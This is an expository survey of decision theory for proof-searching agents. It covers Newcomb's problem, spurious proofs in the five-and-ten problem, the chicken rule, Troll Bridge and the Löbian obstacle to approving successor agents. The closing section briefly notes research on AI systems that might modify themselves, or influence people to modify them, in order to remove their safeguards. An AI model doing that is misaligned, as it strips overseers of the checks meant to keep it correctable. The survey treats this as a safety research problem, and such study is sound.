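The values don't change after level 3. If PA is sound, the greedier agent takes both boxes, finds the large one empty and gets $1,000. At level 0 every search succeeds, including the search for the best outcome, so A fails there and PA can't prove it. A commenter in *If proofs of one-boxing and two-boxing are both valid, which one gets found first?* similarly concludes that such an agent matches FairBot's success only if it searches for "one-sided proofs only". The agent therefore gets the million only if its programmer already knew which proof it should look for.

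### The causal objection

Causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, judges an action by what it causes, and it recommends taking both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe this method using a diagram of causes and effects. One cuts the links that lead into the agent's action, sets the action to a chosen value, and traces the effects forward. The predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, so the action doesn't change its contents, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case.

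Critch answers a parallel objection in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. In his example, two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms print their moves at the same time, so neither output can affect the other. A causal theorist might say that the second FairBot should print "defect" and collect 3 instead of 2. Critch replies that no program can get this outcome, because FairBot is unexploitable as long as its proofs are trustworthy. He compares the case to Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer finds the large box full only if PA has proved something false.

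The reply shows which program earns more. A causal theorist can accept that and still hold that anyone facing a full box would gain by taking both boxes. But Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent evaluates the same change to its program differently depending on when it can make the change. If it can rewrite its code before the predictor reads it, it turns itself into a one-boxer, because the rewriting causes the box to be full. Once the predictor has a copy of the old code, the agent sees no benefit in the change.

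They show that causal reasoning can be expensive. A researcher who holds an agent's original code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent could protect itself by rewriting its code to refuse, but it treats the researcher's prediction, which he makes from the old code, as independent of this choice. If it expects him to predict payment, it concludes that refusing would lose it $150 million instead of $100 million. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the protective change. This is a good reason to want something better than causal reasoning for programs whose code others can read, but it doesn't show that reasoning from proofs is the right replacement.

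### The five-and-ten problem

Even a very simple choice causes trouble for an agent that chooses actions by searching for proofs. Suppose the agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it keeps whichever it takes. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". An agent that proved φ would take the 5.

1. ⊢ □φ → the agent takes the 5, by the agent's code and an assumption about its search order.
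2. ⊢ if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, by the code of the situation.
3. ⊢ if the agent takes the 5, then "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" holds, because it takes only one note and the quoted conditional has a false first half.
4. ⊢ □φ → φ, from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ φ, by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves φ, and the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. Every step is valid, and φ is true, because any conditional that begins "if the agent takes the 10" is true when the agent doesn't take it. PA also proves that taking the 10 yields 10. This doesn't contradict φ, since the two conditionals together imply only that the agent doesn't take the 10. The proof of φ is called spurious because it is a valid proof of a misleading conditional, one that is true only because the agent doesn't take the action.

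PA proves that φ is equivalent to "the agent takes the 5", so line 4 is equivalent to "if it is provable that the agent takes the 5, then it does". The agent mistakenly takes the 5 because it is provable that it will, just as Henkin's sentence is true because it is provable.

Line 1 needs the assumption about search order because PA also has a proof that taking the 10 yields 10. An agent that found this proof first would take the 10. PA must therefore prove that if φ has a proof, the agent finds it before any proof that the 10 yields more than 5. Benson-Tilsen marks the steps that go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it" and points out that they can't always be available. If they were, the agent could prove in the same way that it takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent. The failure depends on the agent knowing its own search order, since it can't carry out the argument without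 that knowledge.

Programmers could create this order by accident. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that checks a proof from a separate search program and acts on it if it is valid. The search program looks only for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. Checking the proof doesn't protect the agent, because the proof is valid.

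Suppose the situation runs a long computation before paying out the 10. A legitimate proof of what taking the 10 would pay has to follow that computation to its end, but the spurious proof can skip it because it relies only on the agent not taking the 10. A program that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the computation ends by paying 0 instead, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right choice, even though the proof doesn't depend on what the computation pays.

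### Playing chicken with the universe

An agent can avoid the problem by calculating the payoff to some other program that takes the 10. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct answers whenever the payoff depends only on the action. But he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction, and these agents have to work out what follows from their own actions.

Vladimir Nesov found a remedy that still lets the agent reason about itself. Before looking at payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent won't take it. If the agent finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately. Decision theorists call this playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule.

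To see how the rule blocks the spurious proof, let T be "the agent takes the 10", and suppose the agent applies the rule to the 10 first.

1. ⊢ φ → ¬T, because taking the 10 yields 10 and not 0.
2. ⊢ □φ → □¬T, from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. ⊢ □¬T → T, by the chicken rule.
4. ⊢ □φ → ¬φ, from lines 1, 2 and 3.

A proof of φ would now make φ false. If PA also proved □φ → φ, it would prove ¬□φ, and therefore its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA can't do that, so it doesn't prove the conditional that Löb's theorem requires.

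If PA is sound, the rule never applies, because PA never proves that the agent won't take an action the agent then takes. But PA can't prove that the rule never applies, since that would mean proving that some sentence has no proof. Reasoning inside PA about what follows from □φ must therefore allow for the rule, which is enough to stop the argument.

A drawback of this rule is that PA can no longer prove which action the agent will take. In the version of Newcomb's problem above, the predictor fills the large box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. Such a proof would also show that the agent doesn't take both boxes, and an agent that plays chicken takes both if it finds a proof that it won't. If PA is sound, then, no such proof exists and the large box is empty. The rule therefore loses the agent a million dollars here, though it gains five dollars in another problem. FairBot also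 defects against such an agent, because PA can't prove that the agent cooperates.

Benson-Tilsen also worries that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and that it might not keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

### Asking an oracle

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) combines the chicken rule with an oracle that correctly answers whether a given sentence is provable, so the agent no longer needs a limit on proof length. He calls that limit a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the situation. The agent first applies the chicken rule. Then, for each action, it finds a payoff u such that its formal system proves "if I do this, I get exactly u", and it takes the action with the highest payoff.

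His version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor that runs the agent instead of looking for a proof about it. The system can then prove from the code of the situation that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If the system is sound, it proves no other payoffs. If it also proved that one-boxing yields $42, the two results would imply that the agent doesn't one-box. The chicken rule would then make the agent one-box, so the system would have proved something false. The agent therefore compares the two correct figures and one-boxes.

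Whenever the formal system proves an exact payoff for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff. However, no computer contains the oracle this agent uses. The agent also has no sensible answer when some action has no provable payoff, which Slepnev says often happens in games between players in different positions.

A reader of the post suggested replacing the chicken rule with a test for misleading conditionals, in which the agent ignores "if I do a, I get u" when its shortest proof uses "I won't do a". Slepnev answered that an agent using such a test could also fall into Löbian traps if someone altered the formal system to make some proofs longer.

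### Agents that know their search order

If the search order causes the problem, a better order might fix it. Benson-Tilsen works out exactly when changing the order fixes it for agents that have an oracle. For each action, his agent has a list of possible payoffs. It goes down the list, uses the oracle to check whether PA proves that the action yields each payoff, and records the first payoff for which PA proves this. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

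For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. The situation is simple enough for PA to prove the true payoff of every action. If PA also proves a false payoff for an action, the two results together imply that the agent doesn't take that action. PA can then prove every payoff for that action, so the agent records the first on the list.

The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and on the first entries of the lists. For the five-and-ten problem, with possible payoffs 0, 5 and 10 and ties going to the ten-dollar note, the results are:

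| First payoff listed for the 5 | First payoff listed for the 10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the 10 |
| 5 or 10 | 0 | the 5 |
| any | 5 or 10 | the 10 |

Most lists work, but only because of where the ten dollars is. If both lists start with 0 and we swap the payoffs, so that the note that wins ties is worth 5, the agent takes the worse note. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only way to guarantee the better choice under every arrangement of payoffs is to begin every list with a value at least as high as any possible payoff. The agent then records a very high payoff for any action that it proves it won't take, which is the chicken rule in another form.

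The greedier agent in Newcomb's problem also started from the highest payoff. If PA had proved that the agent one-boxes, the agent would have found a spurious proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and taken both boxes. The predictor's search for a proof of one-boxing was therefore bound to fail.

Benson-Tilsen claims only "some small evidence" that crippled self-knowledge is unavoidable, and only for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that judges an action by its expected payoff, given that it takes the action, can't evaluate an action that has probability zero. A tiny probability isn't much better. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always takes the worse action, and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it supposes that it takes the best action, it concludes that it is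 broken and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the best action looks bad because of what it would reveal about the agent.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wanted a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would say what follows if a given algorithm had a different output. Their paper *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one approach based on proof search and another based on diagrams that include logical as well as causal dependence. In 2015 they considered neither fully satisfactory. It was unclear how to draw the logical links in the diagrams, or how a change at one point should affect the rest.

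### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has a Löbian problem of its own. Abram Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge* and credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath, who blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. The premises are:

- If the agent doesn't cross, it gets 0.
- If it crosses, it gets 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if PA is inconsistent.
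- The agent knows its own code and the troll's. It goes through the payoffs from the highest down and takes the first action for which PA proves that payoff, checking crossing before staying.

Starting with the highest payoff has the same effect as the chicken rule. Let C be "the agent crosses", and let B be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.

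1. The agent can always prove that staying yields 0, so it crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or 0.
2. Either result conflicts with B, so PA proves ¬C.
3. PA therefore proves that crossing yields 10, as a conditional with a refutable first half. It also proves that it has proved this.
4. The agent crosses whenever PA proves that crossing yields 10, and PA knows the agent's code, so PA proves C.
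5. PA has proved both C and ¬C. It is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

Dropping the supposition that the agent crosses gives B, and dropping the other one gives ⊢ □B → B. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ B. The agent proves that crossing yields −10, proves that staying yields 0, and stays. (Demski's first write-up applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A reader objected that this isn't allowed in general. Taking the suppositions in the order above avoids the difficulty.)

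The levels confirm the result:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| The agent crosses | true | false | false | false |
| Payoff | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent crosses exactly when PA is inconsistent. If PA is sound, it stays where it is, although the bridge would have held.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, but not to its decision, since the agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that the bridge is safe without proving PA consistent. The agent ought to be unsure whether the bridge would blow up, but it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

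An agent that weighs probabilities does no better. Suppose it gives probability 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything refutable. It crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, stays if its probability of staying is 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing is 0. If it is provable that crossing yields −10, the agent would never cross for the expected payoff. It could then cross only because its probability of crossing is 0, in which case the troll does blow up the bridge. So by Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10.

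The size of the penalty doesn't change the agent's choice. If the penalty were 0.000001 instead of 10, an agent that was 99% sure of its own logic should value crossing at about 9.9. It still stays, because it is certain that it would incur the penalty if it crossed.

Learning from experience may not help either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats random exploration, occasionally trying each action at random, as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that learn. Demski lets the troll punish exploration too. He reports, without giving the proof, that an agent that gradually learns which mathematical sentences to believe might cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and never cross again. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

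### Replies to Troll Bridge

Several readers thought the agent reasons correctly. One argued roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. This is right as a description of the agent. Anyone who knew its code and saw it cross should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion.

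Demski answers that what is right for an observer may be wrong for the agent when it is deciding. In his chess example, a player sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the mate, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. A weak player has some reason to think this way, but the reasoning is circular if the move looks poor only because the player has assumed that whoever makes it will play badly afterwards. Demski admits that the agent that acts only on proofs may be more like the weak player who has reason to think this way. The charge of circularity is stronger against the agent that uses probabilities, since it could have crossed as a calculated risk.

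Another reader pointed out that the proof depends on what the agent does when its searches find nothing. If the agent crosses by default, the proof fails. Demski replied that one can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. He hasn't checked this variant in detail. Changing the troll weakens the example somewhat, because each new agent needs a new troll.

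*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) proposes that the agent commit to crossing even if it proves that crossing yields −10. Its crossing would then no longer show that PA is inconsistent, so step 5 fails, the proof doesn't exist, and the agent crosses safely. This works against the original troll, but not against one that also blows up the bridge whenever PA proves that crossing yields −10. With that troll, □B → B holds trivially, so PA proves B, and the committed agent crosses anyway and gets −10, while an agent that heeded the proof would have stayed and got 0.

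Demski prefers to give up the principle that an agent's expectations about its actions must follow whatever it can prove about them. The agent would instead learn its expectations from experience, and they would have to be accurate only for the actions it actually takes. After many safe crossings, it would expect the next one to be safe, even in a hypothetical case where it had proved the opposite. Demski accepts this consequence. A reader worried that an agent willing to ignore a proof here might ignore good evidence elsewhere, and suggested that the agent should instead stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski doubts that this is practical, because the proof is short and an agent that stops so early has hardly begun to think about anything else.

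He leaves open the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and that a reasonable agent doesn't have to solve it. That would be easier to accept if agents could do without the chicken rule, but dropping the rule brings back spurious proofs, which are a problem far more often than trolls are.

### Trusting a successor

An agent may also have to decide whether to build another agent or rewrite its own code. Suppose it approves a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does is safe. Suppose also that the successor takes an action only after finding a PA-proof that the action is safe.

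Let P be "this action is safe", for some action that the successor may take. The first agent can prove that if the successor takes the action, □P holds. To conclude that the action is safe, the first agent also needs □P → P. If it reasons in PA too, by Löb's theorem it can prove this conditional only if it can prove P itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. An agent can approve a successor that uses the same standard of proof only by checking each possible action beforehand. It would then have to do all of the successor's work, and the successor might face situations that nobody foresaw.

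The agent can approve some successors by reasoning in a stronger system than they use. Suppose P states that a control program never opens two valves at once. If P is false, a mechanical check of some moment will show it. PA+1 therefore proves □P → P, as it does for Goldbach's conjecture, whether or not P is true. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can approve a successor that reasons in PA, at least for safety claims of this form. In the same way, an agent that reasons in PA+3 can approve a successor that reasons in PA+2, which can approve one that reasons in PA+1.

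The drawback is that each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the agent is meant to keep improving. An agent that starts with PA+3 can approve three generations, the last of which reasons in PA and can only approve successors that reason in something weaker. Somebody therefore has to decide at the start how many times the agent may replace itself.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski considers the question for AI systems that might modify themselves or influence people to modify them. He argues that designing a system with safeguards isn't enough if the system will have reasons to remove them. He sketches conditions under which an agent's properties persist through such changes, for agents that choose by expected utility and follow one of several versions of updateless decision theory.
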